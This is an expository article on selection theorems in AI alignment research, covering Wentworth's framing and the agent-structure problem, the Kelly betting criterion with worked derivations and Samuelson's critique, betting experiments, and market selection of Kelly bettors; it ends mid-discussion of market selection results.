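# Selection Theorems: Kelly Betting, the Good Regulator Theorem and Ratifiable Policies in Newcomblike Learning

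## What a selection theorem is

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about which features of an agent a selection process favours. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a bacterium, a trader or a computer program. The process may be natural selection, which keeps the organisms that reproduce, a market, where poor traders lose their money to better ones, or machine-learning training, which repeatedly adjusts a system to improve its score. These processes have little in common physically, but researchers who look for selection theorems hope that they produce similar agents, and that they can use mathematics to identify what the agents share without tracing each process step by step.

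John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, introduced the name in *Selection Theorems* (2021), a post on the online forum LessWrong. He defined a selection theorem as a result about which agent "type signatures" a process will select for in some broad class of environments. A type signature is, roughly, a specification of an agent's parts and how they fit together. Most of the theorems he had in mind were older than the name. His list included coherence theorems, which tie avoiding needless losses to maximising expected utility; the Kelly criterion for repeated betting; Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970); and his own repaired version of that theorem, the "gooder regulator". In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, Wentworth called the label "a bad name" and described the aim more loosely, as finding general properties of systems that "pop out of selection".

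In a comment under the post, Linda Linsefors proposed another candidate, from *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies learning algorithms in environments that respond to the probabilities with which the learner chooses its actions, as well as to the action it takes. Wentworth replied that her candidate was "definitely a selection theorem".

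Kelly's result, the regulator theorems and the Newcomblike result therefore belong to one family by its founder's account, although they come from different fields. Kelly's result is about which gambler ends up richest. The regulator theorems are about what the best devices for holding an outcome steady must do or remember. In the Newcomblike result, Bell and colleagues proved that a common type of learner can settle only on a policy whose every action is best given that the learner is following that policy.

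About two years later, Thomas Kwa, another commenter, wrote that little research had appeared under the new name, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at the time. The term has since reached the conference literature. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses it for proofs that an agent must keep certain predictive information to perform well on average.

### Type signatures

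In programming, a function's type signature specifies the kinds of data it takes in and returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" are different functions with the same signature, since each turns a number into a number. Wentworth extended the idea to agents and split it into three parts. *Representation* is an agent's high-level components and the data structure that represents each one. *Interfaces* are the inputs and outputs between the components, and between the agent and its surroundings. *Embedding* is the relation between this abstract description and the physical system that implements it.

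An old mechanical thermostat has a representation, interfaces and an embedding. Its representation consists of the room's temperature and the temperature the owner wants. Its interfaces are two inputs, the warmth of the air and the setting of the dial, and one output, an on-or-off signal to the boiler. Its embedding is a metal strip that bends as it warms, and a contact. The bend of the strip represents the room's temperature, and the position of the contact represents the target. A digital thermostat can have the same representation and much the same interfaces, but it is embedded as numbers in a chip.

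Embedding is much harder to work out in a system that nobody designed. Wentworth's example on AXRP was the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. Biologists readily describe it as keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions, but the models they write down are equations for interacting chemicals, with no term marked "belief" or "goal". Some of the translation can be done by hand. A molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when it senses sugar and loses them at a regular rate, and another mechanism returns the count to a baseline if the concentration holds steady. The count therefore stays high while sugar is increasing, and the cell keeps swimming. While sugar is decreasing, the count stays low, and the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. So the phosphate count embeds a single variable, the trend in sugar. Wentworth wanted a general way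 to make such translations, but did not see one.

*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introductory post by adamk, illustrates why selection favours some features over others with an engineer comparing two floor-cleaning robots. Robot A prefers polished floors until it has polished one, and then prefers the floor bare, so it applies and removes polish forever. Robot B ranks the possible states of a room in one fixed order, finishes and moves on. Robot A also mistakes a photograph held in front of its camera for the room it is in, because its model of the world is only the current image. An engineer who keeps the better prototype at each round will end up with machines like B. For playing Pac-Man, however, a model made of pixels would be good enough, because the screen shows everything there is to know. The definition refers to a "broad class of environments" because a feature that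 helps in only one setting is little guide to what selection produces elsewhere.

As Wentworth observed, a selection theorem usually assumes some parts of a type signature and derives others. Kelly's result, for example, assumes a bettor with some wealth and a set of probabilities, and derives how much to bet.

### The mathematics in brief

A biased coin is enough to introduce the terms that recur in all three results. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time.

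An *expectation* is an average weighted by probability. A $10 bet on heads at even odds gains $10 with probability 0.6 and loses $10 with probability 0.4, so its expectation is 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2.

The base-2 *logarithm* of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to get that number. For example, log₂ 8 = 3 because 2³ = 8. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so doubling a gambler's wealth adds 1 to its base-2 logarithm and halving it subtracts 1, whether the gambler began with $10 or $10,000.

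*Entropy* measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The 60/40 coin is only slightly more predictable, with an entropy of 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

A *posterior* is the probability distribution over something unknown, given what one has observed. Suppose a drawer holds the 60/40 coin and a fair one, and you take one out at random and toss it. If it lands heads, the posterior probability that it is the biased coin is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.545, up from 0.5 before the toss.

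A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always bet on heads" is a policy, and so is playing rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. Bell and colleagues write π(a | s) for the probability that policy π takes action a in state s.

### Being optimal and being found

Many selection theorems don't model a selection process. Wentworth allowed for this from the start: a theorem may only describe a property of optima, the best possible agents in some setting. Using such a theorem to predict what real agents are like requires a further premise, that the process finds the optimum or something close to it. Wentworth's post expresses this premise with the words "all else equal". If one strategy does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, we expect it to win out, all else equal. But the better strategy must be available, and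 the process must be able to reach it.

Adam Shimi, who analysed the programme in October 2021, distinguished selection *criteria* from selection *mechanisms*. A condition such as "no other strategy does better" is a criterion, while natural selection is a mechanism. A mechanism always implies some criterion, but a criterion need not come with a mechanism, in which case whoever applies the theorem has to supply one.

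The premise can fail because training does not always find the best network. A parity function reports whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, which is easy to work out by counting. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied a simple neural network, a program built from layers of adjustable numerical units. They proved that training it with a noisy form of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the numbers in small steps to reduce error, produces nothing meaningful for any fixed parity function above some minimal size. Training can fail even when the network is able to represent the solution. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) reports that a network with 10 hidden units has enough capacity to solve parity exactly on strings of up to 10 bits, but training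 did not find that solution. Adding units helped. *Mind The Gap* (2025) describes a wider pattern, in which researchers can write high-performing solutions directly into a network but ordinary training fails to find them, even for fairly simple problems. Training finds shallow, parallel procedures more easily than long sequential ones. Parity is known to be unusually hard to learn, so these results don't show that training usually fails, but they do mean that a proof about the best network may not apply to the trained one.

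In a related effect that biologists call "survival of the flattest", a genotype that reproduces more slowly can win at high mutation rates because mutations harm its offspring less. In a landscape where height represents fitness, the fast type sits on a tall, narrow peak, and most mutations throw its offspring off it. The slow type sits on a low plateau and loses little to mutation. In an invented example, the fast type leaves 10 offspring and the slow type 8, and a mutation kills 90% of the fast type's affected offspring but only 20% of the slow type's. If one offspring in ten carries a mutation, the fast type has 9.1 survivors on average and the slow type 7.84. If half of them do, the figures are 5.5 and 7.2, and the slow type takes over. The switch happens at a mutation rate of about 27%. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* describes the same switch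 in evolving populations, which above a critical rate lose the higher peak and keep the flatter one. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* recounts that researchers first demonstrated the effect in Avida, a virtual world of self-copying programs, and then extended the experiments to viruses that infect bacteria.

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* makes the fair reply that robustness to mutation is itself a component of fitness, so the flattest type is the fittest where it wins. That restores the link between optimum and outcome, but we can no longer say what the optimum is until we know how the process works, including its mutation rate. Much of the appeal of a theorem about optima was that it left out such details.

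Wentworth recognized this difficulty early. His follow-up post, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), observes that most existing theorems concern optimality and predicts that the important future ones will concern "broad" and "robust" optima. An optimum is broad if small changes to the agent reduce performance only slightly, and robust if the same holds for small changes to the environment. Evolution and gradient descent both move by small steps, so neither can reach an optimum surrounded only by poorly performing agents. Bell and colleagues avoid the missing premise by starting from the learning rule and asking which policies it can converge to. They find that in some environments it can't converge to any optimal policy.

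### Behaviour and structure

Selection theorems also differ in what they constrain. A behavioural result constrains only which outputs an agent produces from which inputs, while a structural result constrains its internal structure. *Behavior versus structure*, a page from a research wiki, illustrates the difference with quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same ordered list from any input but use different steps. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that compute it, so even a complete description of an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its internal structure.

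In 2021, Shimi judged that the existing theorems proved only behavioural facts, namely that an agent must act in a certain way or be able to do a certain thing, while Wentworth's programme needed structural ones. He counted even the gooder regulator theorem as behavioural. Wentworth read it as a statement about internal structure. The case is close, because the theorem assumes that the regulator has a separate memory and then derives what that memory must hold.

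The standard obstacle to a structural result is the look-up table. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) considers a policy that receives one binary observation and returns one binary action at each step. A table that lists the right action for every possible sequence of observations will behave identically, with no model of the world and no planning. Such a table grows quickly, because after 20 steps there are already 2²⁰ possible sequences, more than a million. Altair therefore suggests capping the length of a policy's description. A short policy that matches the table must exploit some pattern, and that pattern gives it structure. Whether the structure would look like an agent's is still open, and Altair says the idea is not yet precise enough to be a conjecture.

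Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof that systems which reliably steer distant parts of the world very probably contain a world model and a search process. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) ruled that showing behavioural equivalence would earn no credit, and named the good regulator theorem among the results that fall short. A successful proof would have to identify the world model and the search process as separate subsystems, each connected to the rest only through a narrow channel. One reply to the post described a program in which these subsystems would be hard to find. It repeatedly samples candidate models of the world and, for each, slightly adjusts a single plan, weighted by how well the candidate fits the evidence. It should reach the same plan as an agent that first worked out what to believe, although it never stores an overall belief. It would generally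 need more computation, and the commenter wondered whether the most efficient version would have to keep modelling and planning separate. Altair's idea about short descriptions is similar. Good performance alone does not seem to determine an agent's internal structure, but a limit on memory, description length or computation may.

As Nayebi notes, classical results show that an agent *can* achieve optimal control by keeping track of its beliefs, but they leave open whether it must. Nayebi proves that it must do so for particular families of tasks, though an agent need not draw distinctions that its tasks never test.

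### Whether "agent" is the right category

The forum writer DragonGod, reviewing Wentworth's post, was enthusiastic about the programme but doubted its focus on agents. In DragonGod's view, "agent" may not be the "true name" of the systems that matter. Any physical object can be called an agent, but calling a calculator one doesn't help predict what it will do. Base language models, which are trained only to continue text, are powerful but fit the traditional picture of an agent badly. Theorems whose assumptions mention only agents might therefore miss important products of selection. DragonGod proposed the term "artifacts" instead, meaning anything an optimisation process produces, from a human brain to the quicksort algorithm, and suggested asking which properties a given objective selects for.

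The objection is a serious one for a general theory of agents, but less so for the individual theorems, which assume very little agency. Kelly's theorem requires only something that repeatedly bets part of its wealth. A regulator can be as simple as a rule that turns observations into actions, and Bell and colleagues' learner is a set of running estimates with a method for choosing between actions. Whether any of these counts as an agent matters less than what does the selecting, what survives it, and whether the result is about behaviour or structure.

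## Kelly betting: why maximising expected log wealth wins in the long run

The Kelly criterion is a rule for how much to bet when a gambler has an advantage and can reinvest the winnings. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, derived it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). The gambler stakes the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth after each bet. If the betting goes on long enough, a gambler who follows this rule will almost certainly end up richer than one who keeps staking a different fraction.

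### The gambler's problem

Kelly imagined a gambler betting at even money on baseball games between equally matched teams. A private wire brings the gambler each result while the bookmakers are still taking bets. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should stake everything every time, and after N bets will have 2ᴺ times the original sum. If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything still maximises expected wealth. But one error leaves the gambler with nothing, and over enough bets an error is certain.

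Suppose instead that the gambler always stakes the same fraction f of current wealth and wins each bet with probability p. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, starting from V₀, the gambler has

V = V₀ (1 + f)ᵂ (1 − f)ᴸ.

The order of the wins and losses makes no difference. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of bets, N, gives the average change in log wealth per bet:

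(1/N) log(V/V₀) = (W/N) log(1 + f) + (L/N) log(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, the share of bets that the gambler wins approaches p as the bets go on. The average therefore approaches the growth rate

G(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in log wealth on a single bet. So a gambler who maximises expected log wealth on each bet, without planning ahead, also maximises long-run growth.

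At the best stake the slope of G is zero, so p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Multiplying out gives p − pf = 1 − p + f − pf, and so

f = 2p − 1.

The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this is its only peak. When p is one half, the formula gives a stake of zero because the gambler has no advantage.

### The 60/40 coin

For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the best stake on heads at even odds is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 20% of wealth. The growth rate is then 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201, or about 2% a bet. The table compares this stake with others for a gambler who starts with $25 and bets 300 times. Its third column gives the result if heads comes up exactly 60% of the time.

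| Stake on heads | Growth rate per bet | Wealth after 180 heads and 120 tails | Expected wealth after 300 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | $2,279 | $9,506 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | $10,504 | $3.2 million |
| 40% | −0.0024 | $12 | $266 billion |
| 100% | minus infinity | $0 | $14 trillion trillion |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, because a few very lucky runs dominate the average. A gambler who stakes everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 at each bet, but after ten bets has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times the original sum and a 99.4% chance of holding nothing.

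The 40% stake is less obviously reckless, because each bet is favourable and the gambler always holds back more than half of the money. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the extra wins from a 60% coin do not quite make up for this. Growth turns negative at a stake of about 39%. Edward Thorp, a mathematician who had used Kelly's rule to bet at blackjack, described the general pattern in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1971). Any favourable even-money bet has a critical stake, and with probability 1, wealth grows without limit below it and shrinks towards zero above it. Staking too little harms growth much less than staking too much. Half the Kelly stake still gives three quarters of the full Kelly stake's growth, while double the Kelly stake makes growth slightly negative.

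### Betting and information

Kelly was mainly interested in communication. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, and had justified the definition by proving that suitable encoding lets messages pass through the channel at that rate with as few errors as one likes. Kelly wanted to know what the rate meant when nobody was encoding anything, and he used the gambler to answer that question.

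At the best stake, 1 + f = 2p and 1 − f = 2(1 − p). Putting these into the growth rate, now with base-2 logarithms, gives

G = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This growth rate is 1 minus the entropy of the coin in bits. For p = 0.6 it is 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits per bet, or 0.0201 in natural logarithms, so wealth doubles about every 34 bets. It is also Shannon's rate for a wire that is correct 60% of the time. A perfect wire transmits 1 bit per bet, so the gambler's money doubles with every bet.

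Kelly then extended the result to bets with any number of outcomes. If the odds leave no profit for the track, the gambler should spread their whole wealth over the outcomes in proportion to their posterior probabilities, given the signal received over the wire. In the special case of the coin, putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails at even odds amounts to staking 20% on heads, because the 40% on tails cancels 40% on heads. Kelly remarked with some surprise that the gambler should divide their wealth this way whatever these odds are, though the odds do affect how fast it grows. Even when the odds are out of line with the true probabilities, having the wire raises the growth rate by exactly the wire's transmission rate.

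When the track does take a cut, the gambler holds some money back, and the best bets can include one that loses money on average. Suppose that the favourite in a three-horse race has a 50% chance of winning, the second favourite 30% and the outsider 20%, and that a winning dollar returns $3, $3 and $2.50 respectively. Kelly's method puts 30% of wealth on the favourite and 10% on the second favourite, and keeps 60% in hand. A dollar on the second favourite returns only 90 cents on average, but the growth rate with both bets is 0.069 per race, against at most 0.059 with the favourite alone. The second bet works as insurance because it pays when the favourite has lost and the gambler is poorer, so an extra dollar adds more to the logarithm of wealth.

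Kelly's result is therefore about beliefs as well as caution. If the track takes no cut, an observer could read a Kelly bettor's probabilities from the bets, and a gambler with less accurate probabilities would grow rich more slowly. But the result is only about behaviour, since a look-up table of the right bets would do as well as a mind that calculated the posterior.

### Why slower rivals fall behind

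Suppose two gamblers start with equal wealth and bet on the same tosses, the Kelly bettor staking 20% and the rival 10%. Each head raises the log of the Kelly bettor's wealth relative to the rival's by ln(1.2/1.1) = 0.087, and each tail lowers it by ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.118. With heads at 60%, the average change is a gain of 0.0051, the difference between the two growth rates. The Kelly bettor's lead, measured in logarithms, is the sum of these changes. By the law of large numbers, its average per toss approaches 0.0051 with probability 1, so from some toss onwards the average stays above 0.0025. The lead after N tosses is then at least 0.0025 × N, and the ratio of the two fortunes grows exponentially. Kelly wrote that his gambler will "eventually get ahead and stay ahead". The same argument works against any fixed stake with a lower growth rate.

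The Kelly bettor can take many tosses to pull ahead. In this example, the Kelly bettor is ahead whenever more than about 57.5% of the tosses have landed heads. The chance of that is roughly 70% after 100 tosses, 81% after 300 and 94% after 1,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reaches a similar conclusion about investments. When risk is low, the log strategy can become almost certain to win within a moderate number of rounds, but for risky business ventures and undiversified speculation this can take a very large number of rounds.

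Kelly compared his gambler only with others who respond to each signal in a fixed way. He left open whether a rival who changed the stake in light of past results might do better. The statistician Leo Breiman settled this question in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961). He assumed that money is infinitely divisible and that a game with finitely many outcomes is repeated independently, with the same known probabilities and odds. The rival may use any rule that depends only on past results.

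The proof works with the rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's. On the 60/40 coin, a rival who stakes a fraction g on heads multiplies this ratio by (1 + g)/1.2 if the coin lands heads and by (1 − g)/0.8 if it lands tails. The expected multiplier is

0.6 × (1 + g)/1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − g)/0.8 = (1 + g)/2 + (1 − g)/2 = 1.

The stake g has dropped out, so the rival's choice of stake makes no difference. From equal starting wealth, the expected ratio is still 1 after any number of tosses. Since the ratio can't be negative, the rival has at most a one in ten chance of holding ten times the Kelly bettor's wealth at any given toss. In the general game, the expected ratio never rises above its starting value. Breiman used this to prove that the ratio converges with probability 1 to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. He also proved that, if a rival never risks losing everything,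 their wealth shrinks to zero as a fraction of the Kelly bettor's if their expected shortfalls in log growth sum to infinity over all the bets.

The condition matters because a rival who departs from Kelly's rule only briefly can win. Someone who stakes 40% on the first toss and 20% on every later one has a 60% chance of going about 17% ahead of the Kelly bettor and staying there. So Breiman's theorem guarantees the Kelly bettor a win only against strategies that keep differing from Kelly's by enough to matter.

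Breiman also considered gamblers who want to reach a target sum. For very large targets, and under a technical condition on the odds, no strategy has a shorter expected time to get there than Kelly's. If the gambler has only a fixed number of coin tosses, the strategy most likely to reach the target is different and more complicated, but its advantage over Kelly's rule shrinks to zero as the number of tosses grows.

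Later work removed most of the assumptions. Finkelstein and Whitley, in *Optimal strategies for repeated games* (1981), allowed bets with a continuous range of outcomes and showed again that the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1. Algoet and Cover, in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988), dropped the requirement that the rounds be independent or identically distributed. Their investor maximises the expected log return at each stage given everything known so far. They proved that no rival with the same information can be ahead infinitely often by a factor that grows exponentially.

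Suppose, for example, that a coin has a 60% chance of repeating its last result. Over time it lands heads half the time, so a gambler who looks only at the overall frequency sees a fair coin and doesn't bet. A gambler who conditions on the last toss stakes 20% of their wealth on a repeat every time, and their log wealth grows by an average of 0.0201 per toss. The winning strategy is now a fixed rule for using information rather than a fixed bet on heads or tails. Algoet and Cover still assume that the investor knows the relevant probabilities, which is a strong assumption in a real market.

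### Samuelson's objection

In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in 2011), Paul Samuelson agreed that Kelly's strategy is "virtually certain" to produce more wealth over a long sequence of bets than a rival strategy would, but he denied that everyone should therefore adopt it. In economics, a person's utility function assigns a value to each amount of wealth, and the standard advice is to maximise the expected value of that function. A strategy can win in nearly every case and still have lower expected utility, because the remaining cases may be disastrous or because a rival's rare successes may be enormous.

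Someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything on the 60/40 coin at each toss, however many tosses there are. A more cautious person might have utility −1/w, where w is wealth. No gain, however large, would make this person accept an equal chance of falling from $25 to $12.50. A 20% stake multiplies the expected value of 1/w by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, so 300 tosses at the Kelly stake are worth exactly as much to this person as not playing. At a 10% stake the multiplier is about 0.99, so 300 tosses starting from $25 are worth as much as $525 for certain, and the gap between the two stakes widens with more tosses. Samuelson pointed out that for any utility function of this power form other than the logarithm, Kelly's strategy is never best and never becomes a good approximation. His earlier *Risk and Uncertainty* attacked the related belief that repeating a bet makes its risk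 cancel out.

A Kelly bettor can still lose most of their money over hundreds of favourable bets. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, describes a simulation in which a Kelly bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each returning $1.14 on average for every dollar staked. In 1,000 runs, the median final wealth was $17,269, and 166 runs ended with more than 100 times the starting $1,000. But 130 runs ended without a profit, and the worst ended with $18. When the bettor staked half as much, only 46 runs ended without a profit, but only one ended with more than 100 times the starting amount. Ziemba defends Kelly betting, but he accepts that Samuelson's points are correct and treats them as reasons for caution about bet size.

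Thorp had replied that he "heartily" agreed the supposed corollary was false, but that his own case for Kelly didn't depend on it. He argued that if you want to be almost sure of having more money than people with essentially different strategies, maximising expected log wealth is the way to do it. He thought this goal was suitable for most institutional fund managers and for rich families who spend little of their wealth, but not for everyone.

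Samuelson also objected to that goal because preferring whichever option is more likely to come out ahead can produce preferences that form a cycle. Thorp gave an example with three dice. One has a 3 on every face, another has four 4s and two 1s, and the last has two 5s and four 2s. The die with 4s beats the die with 3s two times in three, the die with 5s beats the die with 4s five times in nine, and the die with 3s beats the die with 5s two times in three. Thorp replied that the cycle disappears if "more likely" is replaced with "almost certain". If A beats B with probability 99% and B beats C with probability 99%, then A beats C with probability at least 98%. This answers the objection for long sequences of bets, where the probabilities are close to 1, but not for short ones.

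Wentworth avoids the dispute by reading the result as identifying the agents we should expect to find after selection, wherever Kelly's assumptions hold. On his reading, it gives no fundamental reason to want to maximise expected log wealth. Samuelson's argument is compatible with this reading. The cautious person who stakes 10% may be acting sensibly, but will still, in the long run, hold a vanishing fraction of the Kelly bettor's wealth. Nor does a Kelly bettor need to care about logarithms, since someone who staked 20% on this coin out of unreasoned habit would do equally well.

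Kelly said that his gambler's rule had "nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attached to money. The rule depends instead on winnings compounding. He imagined a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. This gambler adds to his wealth instead of multiplying it, and the strategy that gets ahead with probability 1 is to bet the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. Selection by wealth would therefore favour different bettors depending on whether they can reinvest. Even with compounding, the theorem compares gamblers who face the same bets and don't affect each other. Applying it to traders competing in one market, or to organisms hedging their bets against bad years, requires further assumptions.

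### How people bet without such selection

Selection would change little if people naturally bet the way Kelly recommends. Haghani and Dewey (2016) tested whether they do in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, using the 60/40 coin. They gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, enough time for about 300 tosses. They told the players in bold type that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could stake any amount on either side and would keep what they had at the end, up to $250. They learned of this limit only if they placed a bet that could take them that far. Most players were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms.

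Seventeen of them (28%) went bust, finishing with less than $2. A third finished with less than they had started with, 21% reached the maximum, and the average payout was $91. The experimenters' simulations suggested that a player who bet any constant fraction of their money between 10% and 20% on heads would have had about a 95% chance of reaching the maximum.

The average bet was 15% of the player's money, but the players varied their bets erratically, and 18 staked everything on a single toss. Some raised their stakes after losing, and others placed small bets of a constant size. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and those who did so most often were more likely to do it just after a run of heads. Only five had heard of Kelly's formula, and one of them barely doubled the original $25 while another only broke even. Haghani and Dewey saw no sign that the players' betting improved as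 the game went on.

Kelly's rule isn't quite the right standard for this game, because winnings are capped and the time is fixed. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* calculates that the best possible play earns only $6.60 more than a version of Kelly's rule adapted to the cap, which earns about $240. So the choice of standard explains very little of the gap between $240 and $91. A love of risk is also unlikely to explain bets on tails, which have a lower expected return than bets on heads and no larger possible payoff.

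The experiment is evidence of how people bet before they have been selected for past success, so it does not test Kelly's theorem. Training in finance and a few hundred tosses of practice were not enough to produce anything like Kelly betting, so if it is common among successful gamblers, teaching or selection must be the reason. Half an hour of play removed some of the worst strategies but was far too short to leave only Kelly bettors. Half of the players neither went bust nor reached the maximum, and they finished with $75 on average.

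Haghani's firm followed this up with a stock market game in which players saw the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with the prices blacked out, and traded with a $50 stake (Elm Wealth, 2024). About half lost money, one in six went bust, and the average payout was $51.62. The 118 players, all young adults trained in finance, guessed the direction of stocks and bonds correctly only about half the time (The Irish Times, 2024). In Kelly's terms, they had a private wire but extracted almost no information from it, and a gambler in that position should bet very little.

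*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) presents untrained judgement more favourably. When gambles multiplied the subjects' wealth, they chose roughly as people with logarithmic utility would. When gambles added or subtracted fixed amounts, they chose more like people who value every dollar equally. This shift fits Kelly's reasoning, since the best strategy changes in the same way when winnings stop compounding. People may therefore have some sense of when to be cautious, even if they cannot turn it into a steady 20% stake on a coin.

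## Kelly's result in markets and in evolution

Kelly's gambler takes the odds as given, but traders in a market bet against each other, so their bets set the odds. In evolution, the size of a lineage compounds as a gambler's wealth does, because offspring go on to reproduce, though plants and animals don't choose their bets. Economists and biologists have each asked whether something like the Kelly bettor still wins in these settings.

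### A market of Kelly bettors

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if some event occurs and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents is fair if the event has a 60% chance. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyzed a market in which every trader follows Kelly's rule. Each trader has a belief about the event's probability and treats the price as fixed. An auctioneer who takes no cut finds the price at which bets for and against the event balance.

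Suppose Ann thinks an event has a probability of 0.8, Bob thinks it has a probability of 0.4, and each has $50. At a price of 60 cents, Kelly's rule has Ann bet (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or half her wealth, on the event. Her $25 buys 41.67 shares. Bob bets (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or a third of his wealth, against the event, and at 40 cents each his $16.67 also buys 41.67 shares. Because the two sides match, 60 cents is the market price. It is also the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, and Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the market price equals this average for any number of Kelly bettors.

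If the event occurs, Ann ends up with $66.67 and Bob with $33.33. If it doesn't, Ann has $25 and Bob has $75. In general, a trader with belief p who faces a price m multiplies their wealth by p/m when the event occurs and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) when it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of rival hypotheses by exactly these factors. If an observer initially thinks Ann and Bob are equally likely to be right, then after the event they would give Ann a probability of 0.5 × 0.8/0.6 = 2/3, which is now her share of the money. The next price is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.667, which is also the probability this observer would give to the event happening again.

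The price can therefore respond to evidence even if no trader does. In one simulation, 100 traders started with equal wealth and fixed beliefs scattered at random between 0 and 1, then bet 150 times on an event whose true probability was one half. The price followed the observed frequency closely. After 15 rounds, the event had occurred 10 times and the richest traders had beliefs near 2/3. The distribution of wealth matched the posterior of a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior, although no single trader held that posterior.

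Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. They scored each forecast by its log loss, −ln of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Over any number of rounds, the market's total loss exceeds that of a trader who started with a share w of the wealth by at most ln(1/w). With 100 traders who start with equal wealth, the bound is about 4.6. It holds because the trader's final share of the wealth is w multiplied by e to the power of the market's total loss minus the trader's, and no share can be larger than 1.

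The guarantee compares the market with its best single trader, who may be a worse forecaster than the group. Suppose that the event in Ann and Bob's market has a probability of 0.6. The opening price is then exactly right, because their errors cancel. The trader who wins in the long run is the one whose belief has the lower *relative entropy*, the average extra log loss from using that belief instead of the true probabilities. It is 0.105 for Ann and 0.081 for Bob, so Bob gains on her by about 0.024 in log wealth per round. After 100 rounds in which the event occurs 60 times, Bob holds 91% of the money and the price has fallen to 0.43. In the long run it approaches 0.4. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that a market which selects the most accurate trader loses the accuracy it could have had by balancing opposite biases.

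Because everyone in this market bets by Kelly's rule, selection acts only on their beliefs. To find out whether selection also favours the rule, we need traders who bet in other ways.

### Do markets select log investors?

Economists have long used natural selection to defend the assumption that firms and investors behave rationally. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that fail to maximise profits lose resources to those that do, so economists may assume that surviving firms maximise profits. In the 1980s, Lawrence Blume and David Easley began to test the corresponding claim about investors, which they named the market selection hypothesis.

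*Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2008), describes a result they published in 1992. Each trader follows a savings rule, which fixes the fraction of their wealth to reinvest, and a portfolio rule, which divides the savings among securities that each pay out in one possible state of the world. If one trader saves at least as large a fraction as anyone else, divides the savings in proportion to the true probabilities, and no one else's wealth grows as fast, that trader eventually owns everything. An investor with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and enough patience would behave this way. Kelly's result therefore still holds when the traders' bets set the odds, provided the trader who bets the true probabilities doesn't save a smaller fraction than the others.

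In this setting, a trader with correct beliefs can still lose to one with wrong beliefs. Suppose two traders save equally and bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One knows this but always puts 80% of their savings on heads and the rest on tails. The other wrongly believes the coin is fair and puts half on each side. The first trader's portfolio has a relative entropy of 0.105 from the true probabilities and the second's only 0.020, so the second trader ends up with all the money. Later work has looked for winning rules in more general markets. *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game* (Drokin and Zhitlukhin, 2019) proves that a market in which investors compete for the payoffs of several assets has exactly one strategy that is optimal for relative growth. *Evolution in pecunia* (2021) identifies a unique evolutionarily stable strategy even when investing more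 in an asset raises its dividends.

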